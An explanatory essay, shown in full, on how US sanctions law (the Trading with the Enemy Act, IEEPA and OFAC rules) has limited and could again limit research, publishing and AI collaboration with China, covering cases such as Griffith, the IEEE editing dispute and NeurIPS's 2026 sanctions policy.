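The restrictions lasted well beyond the fighting. American libraries could not resume ordinary trade with French booksellers until the Treasury issued a general license in October 1945, more than a year after the liberation of Paris. Soon afterwards, Clapp reported in *The Purchase of Books in Europe* that libraries still could not buy from Germany through normal commercial channels.

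Eighteen months after the German surrender, the Act still obstructed proposals to send American publications to former enemy countries on academic exchange, Reuben Peiss said in a talk in November 1946 (Peiss 1947, *Report on Europe*). Peiss, a librarian who had bought books in Germany for the Library of Congress, also said it was "very hard to find anybody in Washington" who would give a clear ruling. A university that could not get a ruling might well give up an exchange that the government would have allowed.

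### The embargo on China, 1950–1971

The government could use the Act against China in 1950 because Congress had amended section 5(b) in 1933. In March of that year, Roosevelt relied on the section to close the country's banks in peacetime. Congress quickly approved the closure and changed the section to let presidents use it in any national emergency they declared.

Harry Truman declared an emergency on December 16, 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War. The next day the Treasury issued the Foreign Assets Control Regulations, which froze Chinese and North Korean property in the United States and banned unlicensed transactions with either country or its nationals. The rules relied on section 5(b) alone, because section 3 did not apply without a declared war.

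The embargo covered imports of Chinese goods, including books and scientific journals. In the 1960s customs officers held packages of Chinese publications until the recipient obtained a Treasury license. The government defended this as a way to keep dollars from reaching China, and a federal appeals court accepted the argument in 1968.

An American publisher could not send a fee or royalty to an author in Beijing without a license. It could pay the money into a blocked account at an American bank, but the author could not withdraw it. Sending laboratory equipment to China or paying a colleague there for work would also have needed a license.

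Section 5(b) concerned property and financial transactions, so the embargo did not cover an ordinary letter about research with nothing of value enclosed. An American chemist could write to a colleague in Beijing in 1955 without the censors' consent, which a letter to Berlin would have required in 1943. Correspondence was still difficult because American passports were not valid for travel to mainland China for most of the period, and from 1966 the Cultural Revolution disrupted Chinese universities and made foreign contacts dangerous for many scientists.

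Richard Nixon relaxed the restrictions in stages. In July 1969 the government let American travelers bring home up to $100 worth of Chinese goods for personal use and made it easier for scientists, scholars, students and journalists to get passports valid for China. It removed the $100 limit that December. In May 1971 the Treasury authorized new dollar payments to China, and in June Nixon ended the general ban on Chinese imports. An American library could then buy a Chinese journal without applying for a license. Chinese property frozen before May 1971 remained blocked until the two governments settled their financial claims in 1979.

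### Why Congress ended the emergency power in 1977

By the 1970s section 5(b), which Congress had written for wartime, had become an ordinary tool of foreign and economic policy. Presidents had used it for embargoes, import tariffs and limits on American investment abroad. Lyndon Johnson based the investment limits of 1968 on Truman's emergency over Korea, although the fighting there had stopped in 1953. According to Casey and colleagues, congressional investigators found that the country had been in a continuous state of emergency for more than 40 years.

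Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which requires a president to review each emergency every year. In 1977 it passed a law that confined new uses of section 5(b) to wartime and created IEEPA. Coates concluded that presidents kept nearly all the powers they had been using, so the reform did little to limit financial sanctions, though it had more effect on the measures of 1942.

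A president could declare an emergency and issue orders under IEEPA that again freeze Chinese property, ban most trade with China and forbid payments to Chinese authors. But IEEPA does not let the president hold Chinese journals at the border or require a license for a purely personal letter, so the 1942 restrictions on such letters could return only in a declared war.

The government would also need a declared war to take ownership of Chinese patents and copyrights in general, as the Custodian did with German ones. IEEPA allows confiscation only from owners involved in hostilities or attacks, which might include a state weapons laboratory but almost certainly not a private publisher of mathematics textbooks.

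Even a declaration of war might not bring back general censorship of foreign mail, because the December 1941 law that the wartime censors mainly relied on was limited to "the present war", as was section 3(d).

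## Blocking sanctions under emergency powers

In an undeclared war over Taiwan, the president would rely mainly on IEEPA to cut ties with China. The wording of the president's orders would determine whether an American researcher could still legally run an experiment with a colleague in Shanghai.

### How a sanction takes effect

To use IEEPA, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Congress does not have to approve the declaration, and it can end the emergency only by a joint resolution, which the president may veto. Casey and colleagues found that Congress had never tried to end an IEEPA emergency before 2023. The president must report to Congress immediately after using IEEPA and every six months after that.

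An executive order then sets out the sanctions. It can name its targets or describe a class, such as companies in a country's technology sector, from which the Treasury chooses them. It can also ban transactions with an entire country. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* allows the blocking of property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest".

OFAC carries out the order by publishing the names of the people and organizations it designates. It gives no advance notice, because a target could use the warning to move its money. An institute that thinks OFAC has made a mistake can ask to come off the list or sue, but the government may show the judge classified evidence that the institute never sees.

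OFAC also writes regulations that define terms and grant general licenses. The regulations sometimes appear months after the order, but the order is binding in the meantime. OFAC investigates suspected violations and imposes civil penalties, and the Justice Department prosecutes willful violations. The president can also require people to produce contracts, letters and other papers about a transaction. For example, a university might have to hand over years of emails about a dataset it had shared with a Shanghai laboratory.

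The Act also bars courts from holding anyone liable for what they do, or decline to do, in good faith reliance on it. A university that mistakenly ended a lawful project might be able to use that defense, but it could face a penalty for mistakenly continuing an unlawful one, so the Act encourages over-compliance.

Sanctions generally bind American citizens wherever they are, American companies, and everyone inside the United States, including a Chinese student in Boston. The Brookings Institution's *IEEPA and Its Limits* explains that sanctions are not directly enforceable against the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, except under the Iran rules. If an American AI company had a separately incorporated laboratory in London, the laboratory might lawfully keep working with a blocked Chinese institute, but its American employees could not take part.

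### Emergencies already declared over China

A president could act against some Chinese targets without declaring a new emergency, by using ones already declared. Barack Obama declared one over malicious cyber activity in 2015, and the Treasury relied on it in 2025 to block Integrity Technology Group. Donald Trump declared emergencies over foreign technology in American communications networks in 2019, over Hong Kong and Chinese military companies in 2020, and over China's part in the opioid trade in 2025. Joe Biden declared one in 2023 over American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology.

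The cyber and Hong Kong orders issued under these emergencies let the Treasury block people and organizations that meet certain criteria, but the military-company order restricts only trade in the companies' securities, and the investment order covers only investments. A president who wanted to block a Chinese AI institute for helping to blockade Taiwan would probably amend one of these orders or issue a new one. The existing emergencies would save little time, because a president can declare a new one in an afternoon.

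### Taking property during armed hostilities

Blocking freezes property without changing who owns it. IEEPA also lets the president take ownership of property when the United States is "engaged in armed hostilities" or has been attacked. This power covers only property belonging to a foreign person, organization or country that the president determines has planned, authorized, aided or engaged in the hostilities or attacks.

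Confiscation does not require a declared war. On March 20, 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, President George W. Bush determined that the United States and Iraq were engaged in armed hostilities. He confiscated frozen funds that the Iraqi government, its central bank, two other banks and its oil-marketing organization held in the United States, and said the money would help rebuild Iraq.

A president fighting China could do the same with Chinese state money in American banks. For researchers, the important word is "aided", which might cover a company that supplied targeting software to the Chinese navy. If it did, the government could take the company's American patents and servers. The case against a university whose graduates had joined the navy would be much weaker.

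Congress adopted a policy for such conflicts in 1999. When American forces engage in hostilities against a foreign country, the president is to seek, "as appropriate", a multinational embargo and the seizure of that country's foreign financial assets, according to the U.S. Code's *Savings provisions*. If the fighting lasts 14 days, the president must report to Congress on these efforts by the twentieth day. The policy does not restrict researchers, but it would pressure a president to go beyond a few listings.

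### What counts as a service

Blocking bans providing funds, goods or services to a blocked person or for that person's benefit, and receiving them from that person. If a blocked institute wires its share of a workshop's costs to Berkeley, the university must hold the money in a frozen account rather than return it, and report it to OFAC within ten business days.

Services are harder to recognize than money. In *United States v. Banki* (2012), a case about money transfers between people in the United States and Iran, a federal appeals court held that a service does not require a fee. The court reasoned that people could otherwise legally help Iranian companies for free. It relied on dictionary definitions such as "useful labor that does not produce a tangible commodity".

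Debugging a blocked institute's code, designing its experiments or labeling its data would meet that definition, even if the American did the work by e-mail as a favor. IEEPA exempts personal communication and informational materials, so it is hard to tell when a conversation counts as work.

### The prosecution of Virgil Griffith

The best-known prosecution over a talk involved North Korea. Virgil Griffith, an American living in Singapore, was a senior researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. In 2018 he texted a colleague that he would love to set up a node, one of the computers that run the network, in North Korea. He wrote that it would help the country "circumvent the current sanctions".

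That August he learned of a cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang. The State Department refused him permission to travel, but he obtained a visa through North Korea's mission to the United Nations. In April 2019 he spoke to about 100 North Koreans.

Griffith's lawyers said he had presented basic information that anyone could find on Google, and that North Korea had not paid him. Prosecutors said the North Koreans had approved the topics in advance and that the talk was largely about laundering money and evading sanctions. They also said he drew diagrams on a whiteboard and answered questions.

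After the conference, Griffith went to the American embassy in Singapore and reported the trip himself. He later spoke to the FBI three times and gave agents his phone. They arrested him at Los Angeles airport in November 2019, and a grand jury charged him with one count of conspiring to violate IEEPA.

The order Griffith was accused of violating bans Americans "wherever located" from exporting goods, services or technology to North Korea, so it applied to him in Singapore. In *United States of America v. Virgil Griffith* (2021), the trial judge, P. Kevin Castel, refused to dismiss the charge. Following *Banki*, he held that unpaid help could be a service. He left it to a jury to decide whether Griffith's talk was a service or exempt information, and rejected a First Amendment challenge. He also noted that Griffith could have applied to OFAC for a license but had not.

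Castel added that because the charge was conspiracy, prosecutors might be able to prove it even if the talk alone was lawful. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Griffith also went on to pursue plans for moving cryptocurrency between North and South Korea, and tried to recruit other Americans to provide similar services.

Griffith pleaded guilty in September 2021. At his sentencing the following April, he told the judge that he had "arrogantly and erroneously" thought he knew better than the US authorities and the relatives and colleagues who had tried to dissuade him (Van Voris, 2022). Castel sentenced him to 63 months in prison, out of a possible 20 years, and fined him $100,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Citizen Who Conspired To Assist North Korea In Evading Sanctions*. Prosecutors also charged the conference's two organizers, a Spaniard and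 a Briton, with conspiring with him, so foreign hosts can face American charges too.

In July 2024 Castel cut Griffith's sentence to 56 months under a retroactive change to the federal sentencing guidelines. Inner City Press reported that prosecutors had opposed any reduction, alleging among other things that Griffith had tried to steal soap and tea in prison.

Because Griffith pleaded guilty, no jury or appeals court decided whether an unpaid talk about public information is a crime in itself. His texts about evading sanctions and his later plans made the case against him much stronger. An American who lectured in Shanghai on how to test language models would probably not have left similar evidence. But prosecutors could still use the reasoning that Castel accepted if a similar ban on services to China were in force and the speaker knew of it and had prepared the lecture for that audience.

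### Half-owned companies and universities without owners

If blocked persons own 50 percent or more of an entity, directly or indirectly, OFAC treats that entity as blocked even if it is not on OFAC's list. OFAC adds their stakes together, so a start-up is blocked if one blocked investor holds 30 percent and another holds 25 percent. If a blocked institute owns half of a holding company that owns half of a laboratory, the laboratory is also blocked.

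Whether a company is automatically blocked depends on ownership, not control. If a company's chief executive is blocked and owns 10 percent of it, the company is not automatically blocked, but Americans may not sign a contract with that executive.

The 50 percent rule is reasonably easy to apply to AI companies but hard to apply to universities, because Peking University and most other leading Chinese universities are public institutions without shareholders. If OFAC blocked China's education ministry, which oversees Peking University, the rule might not cover the university, because oversight is a form of control, not ownership. One could argue that the state owns the university because it owns the campus, but the rule concerns ownership of the entity itself. American universities would probably suspend their projects until OFAC clarified whether the sanctions applied to their Chinese partners.

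OFAC can avoid the problem by naming the university. In August 2022 the US government blocked the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech), a research university near Moscow, on the ground that it operated in Russia's technology sector. The government also cited Skoltech's work with Russian arms manufacturers. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped found Skoltech in 2011 but had ended the partnership the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Once Skoltech was blocked, Americans needed a license or an exemption to teach there, supply it with a computer or accept a fee from it.

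Listing a university does not automatically block its professors and students. An American may still deal with them in their private capacity, but a joint experiment run on the university's machines, or as part of a professor's job there, would almost certainly involve the university.

An order could also cover universities by defining the blocked government broadly. The Iran regulations block the Government of Iran and define it to include its agencies and any entity it owns or controls, which covers Iranian state universities. An order blocking the Government of China in the same terms would cover Peking University as soon as it took effect, even if the university was not listed by name and had no shareholders.

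### Selected targets or a whole country

A president could therefore block selected institutes and companies, or could impose an embargo like the one on Iran. Blocking selected organizations would leave most Chinese researchers open to contact. If OFAC blocked a Shanghai AI institute, an American could still do joint research with an unlisted university nearby, within the limits of export controls and grant conditions. Projects with several partners would be harder. A paper with authors at both institutions might use the blocked institute's data or computers, and the American would then be receiving something from the institute.

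The US embargo on Iran covers the whole country as well as named people and organizations. It bans the export of goods, technology and services to Iran and the import of Iranian goods and services. A similar embargo on China would bar an American from helping an unaffiliated student in Chengdu to train a model. It would also bar the student from contributing work to the American's project, because that would be an import of services. The Iran rules also forbid Americans to approve or assist a foreigner's transaction if an American could not legally carry it out. Under a similar rule for China, a professor in Boston could not ask a Canadian colleague to take over the Chinese half of a study.

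An embargo would also affect Chinese researchers in the United States. The Iran rules contain a general license that lets Iranians study and work in the United States as their visas allow. Without a similar license for Chinese citizens, an American university might not know whether it could keep teaching or paying its Chinese students.

The table compares the two approaches where no license applies.

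| Kind of contact | With a blocked institute | With anyone in China under an Iran-style embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Personal talk lawful; advice or a lecture prepared for the institute may be a banned service | Same distinction, but for everyone in the country |
| Reviewing, editing and publishing | Work done for the institute may be a banned service unless an exemption applies | Work done for any author may be a banned service unless an exemption applies |
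| Joint research | Banned; unlisted partners remain open | Banned |
| Sharing code, weights, data or computing power | Private transfers largely banned; computing accounts banned | Private transfers largely banned; computing accounts banned |
| Shared money | Banned in both directions | Mostly banned, with few banks able to handle the rest |

### Plans for a Taiwan crisis

Vest and Kratz expected governments to begin with narrow targets. They thought that in a major crisis the G7 countries would act against three groups: China's banks, people and organizations tied to its political and military leaders, and industries linked to its armed forces. Governments would prefer to target industries that depend more on the G7 than the G7 depends on them. Even so, sanctions on Chinese aerospace would directly affect at least $2.2 billion of G7 exports, and Chinese retaliation could affect another $33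 billion.

Sanctions on Chinese banks might disrupt research more than sanctions on additional institutes. If OFAC blocked a Chinese scientist's bank, an American university could not pay the scientist through it, even if the scientist was not blocked and the work was otherwise lawful.

A U.S. Senate bill, the *STAND with Taiwan Act of 2026* (S. 4065), would leave the president less choice. Republican Dan Sullivan sponsors it, with seven cosponsors including Democrat Tammy Duckworth. The bill went to the banking committee in March 2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

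The bill would require the president to decide at least every 30 days whether China had taken, or was about to take, certain steps against Taiwan, including attacking or blockading it, seizing its outlying islands or crippling its critical infrastructure. Congress could also find that China had taken or was about to take such steps by passing a joint resolution, under rules that limit debate to four hours in the House and ten in the Senate. Most of the sanctions would follow within three days of either finding. The blocking sanctions would not require an emergency declaration.

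For researchers, the most sweeping part is a ban on bank transfers. American banks and brokers could not process payments to or from China, or for the benefit of Chinese officials or members of the Communist Party, unless the payment arose from a licensed transaction and did not involve a Chinese account. The ban has no minimum amount, so it would cover a $200 reviewer's fee. The Party has about 100 million members, many of them academics, so the ban could stop a payment to a visiting professor who is a member, even if the professor's account is in Boston.

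The bill would also block China's leaders, all its government ministers, its state-owned banks, and any foreign person that knows or should know it is doing business with the Chinese armed forces. A university with a navy contract or an AI company that sells to the army could be in that last group. The bill would bar American financial institutions, including venture capital funds, from investing for the benefit of China's AI industry.

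Other state entities would be blocked only if they engage in commercial activities on the government's behalf, and the government or the Party holds a stake in them and controls their business decisions. A teaching university with no shareholders and no military customers does not clearly meet these conditions. The president could waive any of these sanctions for a particular person for renewable 90-day periods.

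S. 4065 is therefore narrower than the Iran embargo. Under the bill alone, a Stanford researcher could probably still advise a private Chinese start-up without pay, as long as the start-up did not deal with the military. But no American investor could fund the start-up.

### Listings of Chinese AI companies in 2026

The US government has been cautious about listing China's best-known AI companies in peacetime. In June 2026 a panel of agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

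In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On November 24, the Commerce Department added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba to the Entity List. The department cited the risk that advanced chips would be diverted and did not cite distillation, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The listing does not block Alibaba or the subsidiary.

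The Treasury has used blocking sanctions over technology theft. On October 19, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) announced designations under a 2022 law. One target was a fund of MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up accelerator. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reports that Americans may not transact with the fund except to import goods. But OFAC put the fund on a separate "Non-SDN" list, so a university that checked only the SDN list would miss it.

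Another law allows the president to block foreign companies that knowingly benefit from significant theft of American technology through cyber espionage. It probably does not cover distillation, because a company that collects a model's answers through an ordinary paid account has not broken into a computer, though it may be violating the provider's terms.

### What the tariff ruling changed

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court limited IEEPA for the first time in a major case about presidential power over trade. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, it held by six votes to three that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs.

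Ordinary sanctions still have a strong legal basis after the Supreme Court's ruling against IEEPA tariffs. IEEPA never mentions tariffs, but it expressly lets the president block or prohibit transactions in foreign property, and presidents have used it that way since 1979. The majority described the Act's list of powers as actions a president might take in "sanctioning foreign actors". The law firm Cleary Gottlieb concluded in *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (Cleary Trade Watch, 2026) that the decision left the power to impose sanctions mostly untouched.

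A month before the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, *Tariffs and sanctions* (Smith and Toussaint, 2026) warned that a decision against the tariffs could unsettle sanctions and investment restrictions, depending on how the Court wrote it. Part of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion leaves that concern open. In it, he relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for government actions of extraordinary economic or political importance, and he refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Mondaq's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* argued that challengers to sanctions can now use the same reasoning.

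Only two other justices joined that part, so it does not bind lower courts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. Roberts also stressed that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs before 2025. That is a poor argument against asset freezes, which presidents have imposed for decades.

The argument would be stronger against an order that banned all scientific collaboration with China, including work in which no money or files changed hands. IEEPA's main power concerns property in which a foreigner has an interest. OFAC defines property to include services, but a court might doubt that Congress meant to cover two people planning an experiment on a video call.

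In 2024 a federal appeals court held that OFAC could not block the self-running software of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. The court reasoned that the software was not "property" because nobody could own or control it. At the Brookings Institution meeting, the former State Department sanctions adviser Brad Brooks-Rubin suggested that the decision might be an outlier and that courts would usually continue to defer to the executive branch on national security. Courts would have even more reason to defer during a war with China.

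## Exemptions for publications and personal communication

Even an embargo on all of China would leave some contact between researchers lawful, because IEEPA does not let the president restrict personal communication or the exchange of "information or informational materials", such as books and journals. Americans can rely on both exemptions without a license as soon as an IEEPA program begins, even when dealing with an SDN. But OFAC applies the exemption for information only to finished work, and researchers who collaborate are mostly producing new work.

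### Personal communication

IEEPA has exempted personal communication since 1977. The president may not regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, a letter, phone call "or other personal communication" that does not involve "a transfer of anything of value". OFAC could not stop an American from writing to a friend at a blocked institute about the friend's children, her move to Shenzhen or this year's conference reviews.

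The Act does not define "value". If the word meant only money and property, an American engineer could lawfully help the institute fix a failing training run over the phone. OFAC would probably reject that reading, because it treats unpaid work as a service. It is safer to assume that technical help has value if the institute would otherwise have had to pay for it. Much scientific talk is harder to classify. Two researchers who discuss a published paper may both learn something useful, although neither has done any work for the other.

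The question of value came up in 2020, when Donald Trump used IEEPA against two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat. The government argued that TikTok posts involved a transfer of value because users make the app more valuable to its owner. Carl Nichols, a federal judge in Washington, rejected this argument and blocked the TikTok restrictions. He reasoned that almost every communication service profits from its users, so the exemption would protect very little if the government were right. His ruling confirmed that the exemption extends to newer media, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024).

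A judge in San Francisco blocked the ban on WeChat, which many Chinese researchers use for everyday messages, but did so on free-speech grounds. Both rulings were preliminary, and Joe Biden withdrew the two orders in 2021. The rulings suggest that a president would have trouble using IEEPA to cut Americans off from an app used mainly for conversation. Congress could still cut off access by statute, because the exemption limits only the president's powers under IEEPA. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

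### Finished and unfinished work

Representative Howard Berman wrote the exemption for informational materials that Congress added to both IEEPA and TWEA in 1988 and widened in 1994. It covers imports and exports "regardless of format or medium of transmission", whether or not the exchange is commercial. The statutory list of examples, which includes publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds, is not exhaustive.

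An American library could therefore subscribe to a journal from a blocked Chinese institute, and an American professor could e-mail the institute a published article. The exemption does not cover technology that export-control law restricts for reasons such as national security, or information that the espionage laws protect. It is unclear whether the exemption covers model weights. Weights that a company has posted for anyone to download resemble a digital publication, but they are also working software, and no court appears to have decided whether they count as information under IEEPA.

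OFAC's regulations exclude from the exemption materials "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions" and any "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of existing ones. OFAC added these limits itself, and neither phrase is in the Act. According to the American Historical Association (2004), OFAC reasoned that an American who substantially improves a work from a sanctioned country gives that country a benefit.

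If a researcher in Shanghai has finished a paper on detecting deception in language models, an American journal may import, print and sell it under the exemption. The exemption would not apply if the journal had commissioned the paper and paid an advance, because the paper would not have existed at the time of the deal. An American who wrote half of the paper would be providing a service, as would an American consultant who prepared a confidential report on the same subject for a Shanghai company, even if the consultant delivered it as a PDF.

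The leading case on made-to-order information is *United States v. Amirnazmi*. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer in Pennsylvania, supplied Iranian companies with software that helped chemical manufacturers decide what to make and buy. A jury convicted him in 2009 of violating IEEPA, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. He argued on appeal that his software was informational material. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions and OFAC's rule, distinguishing information that circulates widely in a standard form from information made for a particular customer.

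Without OFAC's rule, a consultant could easily avoid sanctions on services by putting any advice into a document and claiming the exemption. But every publication is unfinished at some point. If the government can forbid Americans to help create a paper, it can prevent the import of that paper, although Congress told the president not to restrict such imports even "indirectly".

The court in *Amirnazmi* deferred to OFAC's interpretation of the statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in this way. Earlier rulings still stand, so *Amirnazmi* binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but a court in California could interpret the exemption for itself. That court might well protect two professors writing a paper for a public journal, but not custom software for a paying client.

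### The dispute over editing

OFAC's rule caused little trouble for scientific journals until the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which then published nearly 100 of them, asked how the rule applied. IEEE had tried to pay for a conference venue in Tehran and found that the transfer would violate IEEPA, according to Physics Today's *US Government Backs Off From Imposing Restrictions on Publishers* (2004), and it then began to ask what else might be illegal. While it waited for an answer, it kept sending manuscripts from embargoed countries to reviewers but stopped editing them. Over a year it published about 30 papers from Iran exactly as submitted.

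OFAC said on September 30, 2003, that Americans needed a license to edit Iranian manuscripts if the changes might substantially improve them. Its examples included reordering sentences, correcting grammar and replacing "inappropriate words". A journal could accept a manuscript without a license if it was ready to print, but a copy editor who corrected a manuscript's grammar without one could, at least in theory, be fined or imprisoned.

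Most other American publishers continued to edit as usual because they believed the 1988 exemption put their work beyond OFAC's control. The exemption's sponsor, Berman (2004), agreed in *Letter from Rep. Berman to Richard Newcomb, Director of OFAC*, calling the agency's position "patently absurd". He argued that editing was incidental to publication, so the exemption covered both, and that publishers should not have to choose between printing a flawed manuscript and rejecting a good one. He also wrote that OFAC's interpretation had threatened the publication of a book of poems by Iranian dissidents.

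A month later, on April 2, OFAC (2004) told IEEE that it could review and copy-edit papers from Iran, Cuba, Libya and Sudan without a license. Reviewers could recommend more data, point out mathematical errors or suggest a different analysis. OFAC allowed this because the author remained free to reject the advice and made any changes personally. Copy editors could correct grammar, label illustrations and format equations, because those changes were necessary for publication and did not alter the substance of the work.

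OFAC did not extend this to joint authorship. If an American scholar's work with an author in a sanctioned country led to "co-authorship or the equivalent thereof", the American was exporting a service and needed a license. A reviewer could therefore tell an Iranian author that a proof was wrong and explain how such proofs usually go, but could not write a new one for the paper.

IEEE returned to its normal procedures at once, but Physics Today reported a month after the ruling that IEEE had not restored the e-mail addresses, database access and conference discounts it had withdrawn from members in sanctioned countries. Most of IEEE's roughly 1,800 Iranian members had already let their memberships lapse, and more than 5,300 members had signed a petition against the restrictions.

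Other publishers were less satisfied. OFAC had approved IEEE's particular procedures, so a publisher that worked more closely with its authors could not be sure the same reasoning applied. Treasury officials said the letter was guidance for the whole industry, but the American Historical Association noted that its wording was much narrower. Peter Givler of the Association of American University Presses argued that OFAC's claim that it could license publishing at all was contrary to both the 1988 exemption and the First Amendment.

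In September 2004, Givler's association and other groups of publishers and writers sued OFAC in New York. Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian lawyer who had won the Nobel Peace Prize the year before, filed a similar suit because the rules kept her from working with an American publisher on her memoirs. That December, OFAC issued general licenses for publishing with authors in Iran, Cuba and Sudan. The licenses gave publishers most of what they wanted, and no court decided in their case whether the rule on unfinished work was lawful.

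### What the publishing licenses allow

The Iran license is still in force. The eCFR's *Authorized transactions necessary and ordinarily incident to publishing* allows Americans to collaborate on a manuscript, edit its substance, commission it with an advance and pay royalties. It therefore permits the co-authorship that OFAC prohibited in April 2004.

The most important exclusion for AI researchers is software. The license applies to "written publications", meaning manuscripts, books, journals and newspapers, and does not authorize services for developing, producing or designing software. Most AI papers report on experiments that require programming. Under a similar license for China, researchers in Berkeley and Shanghai could write and revise a paper together, but they could not jointly write the code that trained the model. It is less clear whether they could divide up the experiments.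 The license covers whatever is "necessary and ordinarily incident" to publishing, and OFAC could argue that running an experiment comes before publishing and is not part of it.

The license also excludes custom consulting, even when the consultant delivers the advice as informational material. It does not cover work on technology that export-control law restricts, either. A joint paper that drew on controlled chip designs, for example, would need a separate license from the Commerce Department.

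The Iran license does not apply if the Iranian government or anyone acting on its behalf is a party to the transaction. For this purpose, however, the eCFR text does not count academic and research institutions, or their staff, as part of the government. If OFAC used the same definition for China, an American could still write a paper with a professor at Peking University, which is run by the state.

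Under OFAC's October 2016 guidance on publishing by government employees, whether the license applies depends on the capacity in which the employee writes. An official at China's industry ministry who wrote on the ministry's behalf would remain excluded, but the license could still cover a paper on speech recognition that the official wrote as a private project.

A publishing license also covers only its own sanctions program. In 2012 OFAC blocked Malek Ashtar University, which has ties to Iran's defense ministry, under a separate program against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. An American who wanted to write a paper with someone acting for the university could not rely on the Iran publishing license alone. Similarly, if OFAC imposed an embargo on China and placed a Chinese laboratory under cyber sanctions, a publishing license for the embargo would not by itself permit joint work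 with the laboratory.

### Whether a new China program would have a license at once

Nothing requires OFAC to include a publishing license in a new sanctions program. The Iran embargo began in 1995 and had no such license until December 2004. When OFAC sanctioned several major Russian banks on February 24, 2022, it issued general licenses the same day for energy, food, medicine, overflights and other matters, but none for publishing. OFAC can thus issue licenses immediately when it expects sanctions to disrupt something important, but it might not prioritize scientific journals in the first week of a war over Taiwan.

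Without a license, an American journal could still publish finished Chinese papers. It could also review and copy-edit them under the reasoning OFAC gave IEEE in 2004, which was based on the statutory exemption and not on a license. An American and a Chinese researcher halfway through a joint paper would probably have to stop if the program banned services to everyone in China.

Journals might be more cautious than the law requires. IEEE left Iranian papers unedited while it sought advice, and Chinese authors now submit far more work to American publications than Iranian authors did then. A journal with thousands of Chinese manuscripts could easily decide to suspend them all before its lawyers had read the new order.

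### Talks and conferences

Mailing a published paper to Iran is lawful, but presenting it there may be unlawful without a license. An American university asked OFAC to confirm that its faculty could give talks on civil engineering in Iran, since the talks drew on published research. According to TURBOFAC, a database of sanctions rulings, OFAC answered that taking part in conferences in Iran, including presenting papers "based on published materials", required a specific license.

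IEEPA also exempts ordinary travel, so the flight to Tehran was allowed, but OFAC treated the presentation as a banned service even though the paper behind it was exempt. The distinction has some basis, since a speaker selects and explains material for a particular audience and answers its questions. Under a similar embargo on China, an American could probably post a recorded lecture online for anyone to watch but would need permission to give it in person at a university in Hangzhou.

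In 2024, OFAC relaxed its position on sanctioned people who speak at an American organization's event. The Foundation for Global Political Exchange, a nonprofit, had wanted five people under blocking sanctions to speak at a 2022 conference in Beirut. OFAC refused to license this because it considered giving them an audience a service. The foundation sued in December 2023, and in November 2024 OFAC withdrew its refusal and said that the foundation did not need a license.

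Morgan Lewis identified four facts that OFAC relied on. The foundation would make no payment to or for the speakers, and would not give them anything of value, such as transport or a hotel room. It had organized the conference on its own initiative and was not acting for them. Neither the speakers nor the other participants would give the other group specialized training or assistance.

The last condition would be the hardest for an AI workshop to meet. An American nonprofit could probably invite the head of a blocked Chinese laboratory to Singapore to explain China's policy on dangerous AI systems, if the laboratory paid its own way. But if the guest taught participants how to test a model for hidden goals, OFAC might call it specialized training. Morgan Lewis advised organizers not to give technical information to sanctioned people or receive it from them. That is a cautious reading, since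 published technical information is exempt. However, OFAC tied its decision to the facts of the Beirut conference and did not accept that the First Amendment required that decision.

The programs that covered the Beirut speakers had no general license for conferences, but the Iran program has one. It lets Americans provide services, including lodging, to Iranian residents who attend public conferences in the United States or a third country, as long as the attendees are not SDNs. OFAC could issue a similar license for Chinese researchers, which would protect an ordinary poster session far better than the 2024 letter does.

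### NeurIPS and the Chinese boycott

The foundation that runs NeurIPS is in California, so American sanctions bind it even though the conference meets in Sydney in December 2026. Its March 23 handbook denied "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned entities, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). In earlier years the conference had excluded only Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), Baptista reported for Reuters.

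The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) explained that the handbook linked to OFAC's general search tool. The tool searches the SDN list together with several lists that carry weaker restrictions. One of these covers Chinese military-industrial companies whose securities Americans may not trade, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named both as companies that could no longer submit papers. NeurIPS had in effect treated a ban on trading these companies' securities as a ban on reviewing their research.

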